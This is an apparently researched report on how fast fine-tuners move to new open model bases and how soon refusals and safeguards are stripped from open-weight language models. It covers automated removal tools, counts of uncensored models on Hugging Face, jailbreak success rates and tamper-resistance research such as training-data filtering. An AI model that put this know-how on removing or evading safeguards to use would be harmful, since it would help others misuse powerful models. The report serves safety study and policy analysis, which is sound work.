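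An archived adapter works only with its old base, so anyone who wants an equivalent for a newer base has to remake or convert it and then find somewhere to publish it. The ban may therefore do more to slow the spread of these models to new bases than to remove the existing ones. It could also give their users a reason to stay with Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL or FLUX.1.

The ban makes later releases harder to study. A researcher would find few models of real people on Civitai for FLUX.2, which came out after the ban, and many in older records for FLUX.1. The ban alone could explain that difference.

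## How quickly do language-model fine-tuners move to new bases?

The most popular base for new language-model derivatives has changed about once a year since 2023, each time within months of a strong new release. Fine-tuners also seem to leave less work behind on old bases than image-model users do, but this is hard to confirm because researchers have counted the two communities in very different ways.

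### From Llama to Mistral, back to Llama, then to Qwen

The best dated figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face. For each month, it calculates the share of new derivatives built on each developer's models. It identifies each derivative's parent from the uploader's label, counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and excludes copies repackaged for home computers.

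| Developer | Early share of new derivatives | Peak | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | 25% in November 2023 | 44% in August 2024 | 11% |
| Mistral AI | Not given | 57% in December 2023 | 4% at most |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% in January 2024 | Still rising in February 2026 | 69% |

For much of 2023, most fine-tuners started from one of Meta's first two generations of Llama. Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September, and by December more than half of new derivatives used a Mistral base. Meta's share recovered with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and peaked in August. Alibaba's share began to rise with Qwen2.5 in September 2024. From May 2025, at least 40 per cent of new derivatives used a Qwen base.

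The date when Qwen overtook Llama is less clear. Lambert and Brand say that Qwen was the leading choice as early as June 2024, but they also attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got past their filter. Since Meta's share peaked two months later, Qwen probably took the lead between autumn 2024 and May 2025, at most eight months after Qwen2.5's release. Qwen's total downloads did not pass Llama's until September 2025.

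These shares don't show whether individual people moved. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its numbers of users and models both nearly doubled in 2025, and a newcomer who starts with Qwen lowers Llama's share even if every Llama user carries on as before. Every upload carries its publisher's name, so a researcher could check which base each publisher of a Llama 3 fine-tune used next, but nobody appears to have done this.

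In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research. Developers had added a steady 180 to 210 a day since January, so at least a quarter of the total dates from those seven months. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000. Alibaba may be counting models on other hubs, or models with no parent label.

The steady daily total doesn't show whether people moved to Qwen3.5, the replacement that matters most to Qwen users. Alibaba released it in February 2026, but the total would look the same if people had kept fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Only counts for each generation could show which happened. There is now a new opportunity to collect them, since Qwen's *Collections* page shows the company uploading Qwen4 models in early December 2026.

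### Wide, shallow family trees

How easily fine-tuners can switch depends partly on whether they build on a developer's release or on each other's work. To investigate this, Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees by tracing the parent labels of 1.86 million models back to models with no recorded parent. For their main comparisons, they used only fine-tuning links, because merges would have turned the trees into networks.

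The family trees of fine-tuned models are mostly wide and shallow, although some lines run to nearly 40 generations. In about 21 per cent of the 191,072 fine-tuning links in the data, the parent was itself a fine-tune, and in about 6 per cent the parent's own parent was too. Some of those parents are developers' own chat versions, which count as fine-tunes of the pre-trained model, so the share of links that build on another user's fine-tune must be smaller than 21 per cent.

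Most fine-tuners can therefore switch to a new base without waiting for anyone else to remake an intermediate model. People who merge models depend more on others, because they need compatible models to combine, and a new base may have few at first. In the sample of popular models that Longpre and colleagues labelled by hand, merges fell from 3.8 per cent of downloads in 2023 to 1.3 per cent in 2025.

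Laufer and colleagues describe change from parent to child as fast, but they measured it per generation, not over time. They compared the models' descriptions, including licence, languages and task, rather than their weights. The licence changed in 15 per cent of the parent-child links they examined and the task in 23 per cent. The child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's. These figures don't measure the carry-over lag, because a fine-tune published a day after its parent counts the same as one published two years later.

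They also found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Uploaders tend to make the same changes, such as listing fewer languages, usually just English. About 30 per cent of derivatives have documentation labelled as automatically generated, which suggests that many people use the same few training programs. Once those programs support a new base, their users can start fine-tuning it.

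The ten largest trees grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The final slowdown may have occurred because fine-tuners moved to a successor, or because they had already made most of the fine-tunes they wanted.

### What downloads and discussions add

Longpre and colleagues tracked how developers rose and declined across 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads, mainly of small models that classify or index text. Diffusion models, which generate images, then rose from under 1 per cent of downloads to 20 per cent in a year. Chinese language models have gained share since late 2024, and DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14 per cent of downloads in the last year of the data.

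This history is better at showing which new models people adopt than how long they keep using old ones. Longpre and colleagues use a one-year limit to filter out automatic downloads, so a base drops out of their main figures a year after its release, however many people still use it. Neither the filtered count nor the full one shows how many people deliberately stay with an old base.

Discussion activity is another sign of when interest in a model fades. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected comments and proposed changes for 1.12 million models on Hugging Face, from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent of the models had any, and on those, activity lasted 43 days on average. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, activity fell steeply in the first 50 days, and the largest communities tended to decline most.

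Choksi and colleagues conclude that most models become obsolete quickly and that some communities are nomadic, moving from one model to the next. Their main example is people who use MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, whose comments cluster around each new release in turn. They found similar patterns for models tagged with finance, role-playing, art and text-to-image. These are patterns in groups, though, and would look much the same if every release attracted different people.

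The 43-day average is weak evidence that people stop using a model. The models with any discussion had only about three comments or proposed changes each, and many were new when data collection ended, so their discussions may have continued. Many comments also come from people who can't get a model to run, and they may stop commenting because the problem is solved.

Daily downloads of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the 2026 series, rose after its first week, so an early burst of discussion could be a misleading guide to how long interest lasts. Lambert and Brand report 166,000 downloads in the first week, 2.4 million by day 30 and 6.3 million by day 60, or about 24,000 a day in the first week and 130,000 a day in the second month. Automatic downloads inflate these numbers, but there is no sign in them that interest collapsed after a few weeks.

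### Image understanding spreads differently

Teaching a text model to understand images is harder than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires an extra component to process images and many images paired with text. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used Laufer and colleagues' data to study how this ability spread.

Some model families could handle pictures as well as text much sooner than others. The first Gemma model that could do so appeared about one month after the first text-only Gemma, while the gap for GLM, a Chinese family, was about 26 months.

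Users rarely added vision to text models themselves. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50, or 0.2 per cent, were labelled as vision-language models, which answer in text about pictures. The rate briefly reached 0.9 per cent in November 2024 but did not keep rising. Of the 1,063 vision-language fine-tunes, 1,005 started from a base that could already process pictures. Three parent models accounted for nearly half of the links between vision-language models.

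About 60 per cent of vision-language models had no recorded parent. Cebrian takes this as a sign that vision usually enters a model family through a newly built model, which others then fine-tune. Some of these models must have unrecorded parents, since a developer can build a vision-language model from an existing text model without naming it. But even if there were ten times as many conversions from text to vision-language models as recorded, they would make up only about 2 per cent of fine-tunes of text models.

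When an ability needs new components, how long it takes to carry over depends mainly on when a developer releases a suitable base. The rapid shift of ordinary fine-tunes to Qwen is therefore a poor guide to how soon users could restore such an ability.

### Do language-model users leave less behind?

| Evidence | Language models | Image models | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions on Hugging Face | Move to new releases | Move to new releases | Yes, but they measure comments |
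| All derivatives so far | Llama had about a fifth as many as Qwen in August 2026 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 still led SDXL's variants in May 2025 | Roughly |
| New derivatives each month | Published by developer | No full monthly series by base | No |
| Continued use of old bases | Hard to separate from automatic downloads | Hard to separate from automatic downloads | No |

Cumulative derivative counts give the most useful comparison. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, which puts Llama at about 32,000. Qwen had probably been attracting more new work than Llama for 15 months to two years. On Civitai, by contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still ahead of SDXL's variants almost two years after SDXL came out. This suggests that language-model users moved away from their old base more than image-model users did.

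Much of that difference could come from how researchers group the models. The language figures combine every generation of Qwen, while the image figures separate Stable Diffusion 1.5 from SDXL. If researchers also grouped image models by original developer, both would count as Stability AI models, and the move from one to the other wouldn't show up in the figures. If they split Qwen by generation, Llama 3 might still be close to the largest group. The sites also differ, since Civitai mostly holds small adapters and Hugging Face has many full fine-tunes.

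Fine-tuners also kept building on Llama, which accounted for about 10 per cent of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, even though Meta released few models. If Qwen's 69 per cent in February 2026 corresponds to about 200 derivatives a day, Llama's 11 per cent would be about 30 a day. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from counts with different filters.

New work probably shifts to new bases faster among language models than among image models, given that the leading language-model developer changed three times in about two years. Image models have no equivalent monthly record. Judging by the first Flux adapters, though, the earliest adopters may be equally quick in both communities.

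### Why some fine-tuners move and others stay

A better base improves almost everything that people build on it. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of up to 2,934 language models. Accounting for which models descended from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. A fine-tune evidently inherits much of its base's ability, so someone who stays on an old base also keeps many of its weaknesses. Those weaknesses matter less for an image adapter whose users already like how its pictures look.

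The new base also has to fit on the user's hardware. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen comes in many small sizes, so a person who fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could move to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and keep the same graphics card. Image users who moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1 [dev] had to accept a much larger model, with nearly 12 billion parameters instead of about one billion.

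Hardware may also explain why Llama users didn't move to Llama 4 in 2025. Its smallest version had 109 billion parameters, far too many for most home computers. Similarly, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes limited adoption of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, companies known mainly for very large models. In February 2026 Chinese developers accounted for 70 per cent of new derivatives and Qwen alone for 69 per cent, leaving about 1 per cent for DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers, despite their strong models.

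Existing add-ons probably discourage image-model users from switching bases more than they discourage language-model users. Image-model users can combine several adapters in one picture, so leaving Stable Diffusion 1.5 means giving up a library of tens of thousands of styles and characters, most of them made by other people. Language-model users more often run one fine-tune at a time. If its maker still has the training data, they can remake it for the new base without waiting for the rest of the community.

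Even so, people who had built something on Llama seem to have left more slowly than people who only used it. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Meta's share of text processed by open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, though the data cover only the ten most used models each month, so Llama models outside the top ten are not counted. Fine-tuners have to train again when they switch, whereas OpenRouter customers only have to change the model's name in their settings. But OpenRouter's customers tend to choose large models, and many people run small Llama models at home, so the need to retrain may explain only part of the difference.

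## How soon are safeguards removed from a new language model?

In the one case with a precise time, someone stripped a popular new model of its refusals within hours of its release. Nobody has measured how long this usually takes. The larger studies count stripped models by upload date but don't compare those dates with each base model's release date. They do show how automation changed the removal of safeguards and how much later people put stripped models to use.

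### The dated cases

The shortest reported lag is 90 minutes. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in May 2026, says that the creator of an automated removal tool claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He is the only source for this claim, and he has an interest in people believing that his tool is fast. It is also unclear when he published the modified model, how often it still refused requests, and whether it was as capable as the original.

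The claim is plausible, though. The Financial Times used the same tool on Meta's Llama 3.3 and finished in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on topics the original had refused to discuss. But Llama 3.3 was more than a year old and programmers had long since adapted their software to it, so the test shows how long the work takes once that support exists. Gemma 4 was an unusually easy target in this respect, because even llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers, could run it on release day.

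For other models, only an upper limit on the lag is available. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes versions of two recent Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1, that were available without safeguards on 11 November 2026. Hugging Face had already taken down another such version of GLM-5.3 in early October. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) still treated the previous version, GLM-5.2, as new on 25 June, so the lag for GLM-5.3 was presumably no more than about 15 weeks. The limit for Kimi K3.1 is also about 15 weeks, counting from the release of its predecessor's weights on 27 July. Both lags could have been as short as a day or two.

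| Base model | What happened | Who vouches for it | What it says about the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Stripped within 90 minutes of release | The removal tool's author | 90 minutes, if he is right |
| Llama 3.3 | Stripped in under ten minutes | The Financial Times, which did it | Nothing, since the model was old |
| GLM-5.3 | Stripped version taken down in early October 2026 | Stokel-Walker | At most about 15 weeks |
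| Kimi K3.1 | Stripped version on offer by 11 November 2026 | Stokel-Walker, relying on the uploader's label | At most about 15 weeks |

The time until someone published the first version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed may greatly overstate how long those safeguards held. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, and they report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. If they are right, GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection from the first day. People published versions without the safeguards anyway, and the maker of one says that it still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

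A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and managed to tamper with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. When a popular model has no known version with its safeguards removed, the most likely reason is therefore that nobody has published one yet. Survival analysis treats the lag between such a model's release and the first version without safeguards as still running.

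### What 10a Labs counted

10a Labs gives the fullest record of models stripped of their safeguards, covering uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. After GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results, 12,360 repositories remained. Of these, 3,471 were originals, where the maker had removed the safeguards, and 8,164 were repackaged copies, where somebody had only compressed or converted an existing stripped model. The rest were 547 merges and 178 datasets. 10a Labs counted repositories, so two uploads of the same weights count twice.

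Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, so the number of mistakes is unknown. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough guide. The team compared its own detector with simpler methods on 2,436 models it had already labelled, half of them uncensored. Keyword matching classified 74 per cent of the models correctly. A language model that read each description classified 85 per cent correctly, and about 88 per cent of the models it flagged as uncensored really were.

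If GPT-5 did no better than that, about 400 of the 3,471 originals would be mistakes. It probably did better, because Lin and colleagues used the older Llama 3.3. But Lin and colleagues could only label test models that had fairly clear descriptions, and many real uploads include almost no information about how they were made.

At least 1,055 accounts published an original stripped model, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Just 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the originals. Of all entries, 41 per cent are small models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which run on gaming graphics cards and many laptops.

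At first, people who strip safeguards from models seem to have moved to Alibaba's Qwen at about the same pace as other fine-tuners. Chinese models were the base for 1 per cent of new stripped uploads in the first quarter of 2024 and 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Qwen accounts for 80 per cent of the Chinese-based uploads that 10a Labs could identify over the whole period. If that share held in the second quarter of 2025, about 44 per cent of new stripped uploads used Qwen. Lambert and Brand's figures for ordinary derivatives are similar, with Qwen at 1 per cent in January 2024 and at least 40 per cent from May 2025.

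After that, Qwen's share of ordinary derivatives kept climbing, to 69 per cent in February 2026, while the Chinese share of stripped uploads stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs counts repackaged copies and Lambert and Brand do not, but the gap of about 20 points is probably too large for that to explain. A few prolific publishers could explain it. One of them stripped models from 72 families in 79 days, and 83 per cent of that person's models had Western bases.

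At a rate of almost one family a day, one person could plausibly remove refusals from every notable small model in the week it came out. Someone who removes refusals wants the same result from every model, so they can use much the same procedure each time. An ordinary fine-tuner who moves to a new base also needs the training data for that particular fine-tune. We don't know whether this person worked that quickly, because 10a Labs doesn't say how old the 72 base models were at the time. Many had probably been available for months.

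### Did automation cause the rise?

In November 2025 people began using the automated tool that the Financial Times later tested. Until then, according to 10a Labs, anyone who wanted to remove a model's safeguards needed some knowledge of how the model worked inside. The tool let them do it with a single command. The number of original stripped models then rose from an average of about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half, an increase that 10a Labs attributes to the tool.

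Its figures show that the tool can't account for the whole rise. It found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5 per cent of that month's originals. In early 2026 the share was 54 per cent. Applying a 55 per cent share to the whole period gives this rough split.

| Originals per month | Before November 2025 | Afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made with the tool | 0 | about 186 | +186 |
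| Made in other ways | about 89 | about 152 | +63 |
| Total | about 89 | about 338 | +249 |

About a quarter of the increase came from people who did not use the tool, or at least did not report using it. More people may have become interested in models without safeguards that winter, or developers may have released more base models worth stripping. Either would have raised output even without the tool, and some of the tool's users would then have removed safeguards by another method.

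The average of 89 may also hide earlier growth. If output had climbed steadily from 30 originals a month in January 2024 to 148 in October 2025, the average over those 22 months would still be 89, but the later figure of 152 a month would be barely higher than October's. Monthly counts from before the tool would show whether this happened, and two other studies offer partial ones. Lin and colleagues found that uploads of uncensored models, most of them compressed copies, grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so there was strong growth long before automation. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found the fastest growth in the second half of 2024 and an apparent slowdown by August 2025, which makes a steady climb up to the tool's release less likely.

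Search methods could also exaggerate the tool's effect. Models made with it are often labelled with its name, which makes them easy to find by keyword, whereas a fine-tune that happens to remove refusals may have an innocuous name. Part of the increase could therefore be due to more labelling. But 21 per cent of all originals had no indication of how they were made, and some of the recent ones may also have come from the tool, which would put its true share of output above 55 per cent.

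The best evidence for the tool's influence is the number of newcomers. About 640 accounts had published an original before November 2025, or roughly 29 new accounts a month. At least 415 more did so over the next four and a half months, or about 92 a month. People who used the tool were also more likely to publish again. Of these, 48.7 per cent published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning. By making the work easier, the tool probably brought in more people and kept them publishing.

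If people who didn't use the tool would have produced about 152 originals a month anyway, the tool roughly doubled output. That is a large effect, but only about half the size of the near-fourfold rise. The effect would be smaller still if some of the tool's users would otherwise have removed safeguards by hand.

The date when the first stripped version of a new model appears depends on the fastest person, so a doubling of output doesn't necessarily halve the wait. Hundreds of capable people were at work before the tool existed, and the work already took little money or time. Sokhansanj cites one team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under 200 dollars, and another that needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card for a version of Llama 2. For a famous release, automation may have saved only hours or days. It probably made more difference to obscure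 models that no expert had worked on.

Counts published later in 2026 suggest that growth continued. The tool's author told the Financial Times in May that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. 10a Labs' figures imply that the tool had produced only about 840 original models by early March, or about 2,850 uploads if each had the average number of repackaged copies. The author's total is therefore believable if it includes copies. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one common technique, up from about 600 in 2024. By July there were more than 6,500 under three common labels, according to Stokel-Walker. These totals overlap, and because each counts labels, they have the same weakness as the keyword searches.

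### Why three studies found different totals

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models, more than Sokhansanj's 8,608, even though they stopped collecting two months earlier. This is mainly because they define an uncensored model differently, as one without proper safeguards, whether somebody removed them or the developer never added any. Their most downloaded example is Mistral 7B v0.1, a pre-trained model that never had safety training. Such a model may well be useful to a criminal, but it has no safeguards to remove, so there is no delay between release and removal to measure.

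Their method can also find uncensored models that a keyword search would miss. They built a network linking 17,104 models to their parent models and training datasets, then trained a classifier on models with known labels. If an unlabelled model descends from an uncensored one and was trained on a dataset full of harmful answers, the classifier can infer that it is uncensored. It classified 98.9 per cent of the labelled models correctly.

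Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest safety removal, but he also included "roleplay". People make role-playing models for many reasons, and some of these models presumably still refuse harmful requests. His search will also have missed some models whose safeguards had been removed, so his total could be too high or too low. The 10a Labs count is the strictest of the three because it includes only deliberate removal, but it covers six more months than Sokhansanj's, including the months after automation.

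| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads covered | To 1 July 2025 | To 9 September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Main method | Links between models and datasets | Keywords, including role-play | Keywords and known publishers, then GPT-5 |
| Includes models that never had safeguards | Yes | Not on purpose | Not on purpose |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
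| Of which compressed or repackaged | 8,647 | At least 4,609 | 8,164 |
| Remainder | About 2,950 | At most about 4,000 | About 4,200 |

Copies make up at least half of Sokhansanj's total and most of each of the others. Without copies, the totals are much closer, but partly by coincidence, because the studies cover different periods and the remaining totals include different things. 10a Labs' 3,471 originals are the better starting point for estimating how much safety removal takes place, while the larger totals better describe how easy it is to find a copy.

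None of the three studies reports how long after a model's release its safeguards were removed. Lin and colleagues date the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022, but that is Hugging Face's placeholder date for older uploads. Sokhansanj, who comes closest, noticed that uploads jumped after major releases such as Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's first model that autumn, and took this as a sign that people had established routines for adapting new models. He also suggests that uploads later slowed because there were few notable new base models. Both ideas are consistent with a short lag, but he plotted uploads by month, which can't distinguish a lag of two days from one of three weeks.

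### Do stripped models still refuse?

Sokhansanj sent 50 requests on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and instructions for crime to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Nearly all the requests were plain and direct. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0 per cent of them, and the unmodified models with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs quotes 74.1 per cent for modified models, a figure from an earlier draft of the study.) Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to classify the answers. In a sample of 300, its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on whether the model had complied 99.7 per cent of the time.

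The average for unmodified models depends heavily on a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, which complied with 39 per cent of the requests. The other four unmodified models averaged about 14 per cent. Sokhansanj chose one modified model from each family and favoured large, recent ones, so they were not a random sample. Their compliance rates varied a good deal and did not consistently rise with model size.

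Lin and colleagues found a smaller difference in a similar test. Their 84 uncensored models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23 per cent for 22 ordinary models. In both studies, a typical uncensored model answered most harmful requests but still refused some. The first uncensored version uploaded after a release may therefore be only partly successful, and somebody else may improve on it a week later.

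### From a stripped model to its use

A version of a model without safeguards can exist for some time before many people can run it, and longer before anyone builds it into an application.

Most people need a version that runs on ordinary hardware, and small models often do from the start. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, and the most common repository size is 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a graphics card with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone has to compress larger models first. At least 53.5 per cent of the repositories contained files in the format that llama.cpp reads. Repositories labelled as quantised (compressed) made up 47.5 per cent of the total but only 10.1 per cent of tracked downloads.

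10a Labs' data include an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, but the copies are very unevenly spread. One publisher's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each. The remaining originals had fewer than two each on average, and some probably had none. How quickly a model is copied seems to depend on demand. Some repackagers take public requests, and only 24 per cent of those who publish originals also repackage models, so a model usually has to attract somebody else's attention. When a commercial AI service paid for a stripped version of a Mistral model, others published 73 repackaged copies of it. 10a Labs recorded the upload date of every copy, so the delay between each original and its copies could be calculated, but the company doesn't report it.

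10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 projects that use or recommend a stripped model. People created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before automation raised the supply of stripped models, so the extra supply can't have started the speedup.

10a Labs instead links the growth to a popular program for running models at home, whose built-in library lets users install a stripped model with one command. Instructions for 43 per cent of the projects mention that program, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the projects use a single family of stripped models that is available by default in the library. Convenience is therefore a likely explanation, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Programmers were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, and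 without a count of ordinary projects, no one can tell how much of the growth was specific to stripped models.

Applications also tend to keep using old models. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that ran on uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play and unrestricted chat. The researchers collected their data in 2025, when stripped versions of much better models were available, but the three most common models all dated from 2023. Eighteen services used the most common one. The operators may have had little reason to switch if their old model still wrote acceptable role-play. A new release can therefore take far longer to reach such services than to be stripped of its safeguards, and many releases may never reach them.

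Estimates of how many of these applications are harmful vary with who classifies them. 10a Labs labelled 25 per cent of the GitHub projects in its dataset as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues, who had two security professionals review 229 GitHub projects by hand, considered only 14 (6 per cent) to be built for malicious services. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling unsuitable for a general audience, including one that imitated Hitler. 10a Labs found 257 cybersecurity tools, which could include both attackers' software and programs for testing one's own defences.

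Few companies offer stripped models as hosted services, at least openly. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among 529 models on the marketplace OpenRouter. Most users therefore have to run a stripped model themselves or find a specialised service, which matters more as models grow too large for home computers.

Criminal use is the hardest stage to put a date on. Developers have no record of how a stripped model is used on a private computer, and NPR found only scattered reports of misuse, including one about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with such a model. In June 2026 a security researcher told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs found so far were not very good. He thought attackers wanted to use language models on a much larger scale but did not yet have the skill.

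## What slows the loss of safeguards?

Removing the refusals from Gemma 4 reportedly took 90 minutes, but Gemma 4 was an easy target. People may have to wait longer for a version without refusals if the model is very large, if its developer filtered the training data or trained it to resist tampering, if removing the refusals damages the model, or if model hubs take down the modified copies. Developers can also delay releasing the weights.

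### Very large models

Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison. Holding it in memory would take 65 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Compression can't help as much as it does with most models, because the file already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter. Even at one bit per parameter, the weights would fill 350 gigabytes. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for any one token, according to Unsloth's page for the model. This reduces the computation needed, but all the parameters must still be stored because the next token may need different ones.

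A model's size doesn't seem to delay the removal of its safeguards by much, because anyone can rent a machine big enough to load and alter the weights. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models, at about 1,200 dollars. This figure is second-hand, from a personal blog, but many people could afford it even if the true cost were several times higher.

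Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, provides a better test of speed. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 26 October that Moonshot had not yet released the weights but had promised them by 4 November. Stokel-Walker reported that somebody was advertising an unrestricted version on Hugging Face by 11 November, though the advertisement doesn't prove that the version works. The lag was therefore at most 16 days, or about a week if Moonshot waited until its deadline, whereas counting from K3's release gives 15 weeks.

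Model size probably has a greater effect on how well the result is checked. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 trials for each combination of model and method. It tried only two kinds on a 32-billion-parameter model and one on a 70-billion-parameter model, with 30 trials each, presumably because larger models cost more to run. Someone working on a model 40 times larger than that can afford even fewer trials, and is more likely to publish a version they have hardly tested.

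Size is the most obvious limit on use, since almost nobody can run K3 at home. Hosted services weaken this limit. On release day, most of the providers that offered K3 through OpenRouter charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the original model. Models stripped of their safeguards were still rare on OpenRouter in late 2025. But *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), an article in a minor outlet, describes a subscription service, launched that September, that runs open-weight models without their safeguards. If services like this one offer the largest models, their customers won't need any special hardware.

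A hosted service at least has an owner and payment records, so the authorities have someone to contact. K3's licence also requires hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, but only if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. A small service selling a version with the safeguards removed would be exempt.

### Knowledge the model never had

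Training a model to refuse questions about a dangerous subject usually doesn't remove the information needed to answer them. Fine-tuning mostly makes small changes to behaviour and leaves what the model learned in pre-training in place, so removing the refusals takes little data. If the developer filtered the subject out of the training data, somebody also has to train the model on it, which requires suitable texts and enough expertise to tell whether the answers are right.

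The UK AI Security Institute worked with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the University of Oxford to test how well filtering training data works as a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4 per cent of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final phase of training and restored about half of them. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training did.

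The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Many of the questions could be guessed without knowing the biology, and always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

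The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens about the subject. The protection lasted through all 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. In earlier research, safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts the way a model processes dangerous subjects. In this study, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not change what the filtered models knew about the missing subject.

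O'Brien and colleagues doubt that 10,000 training steps is a lot. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, and 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. They think finding good data would be harder. The datasets and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This estimate is a guess, and nobody has measured how many weeks or months these needs would delay an attacker.

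Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The researchers made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the relevant abstract first. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it without a model's help. But a model that can explain the text could still help someone who can't understand it.

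Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning facts but not attitudes. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn specific facts but can be rude or obliging without them. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, quoted in *Free software easily strips guardrails from Meta, Google's open AI models*, warns that filtering could leave models too naive to recognize malicious intent. This matters less once somebody has removed a model's refusals, because the model will then help even if it recognizes the intent.

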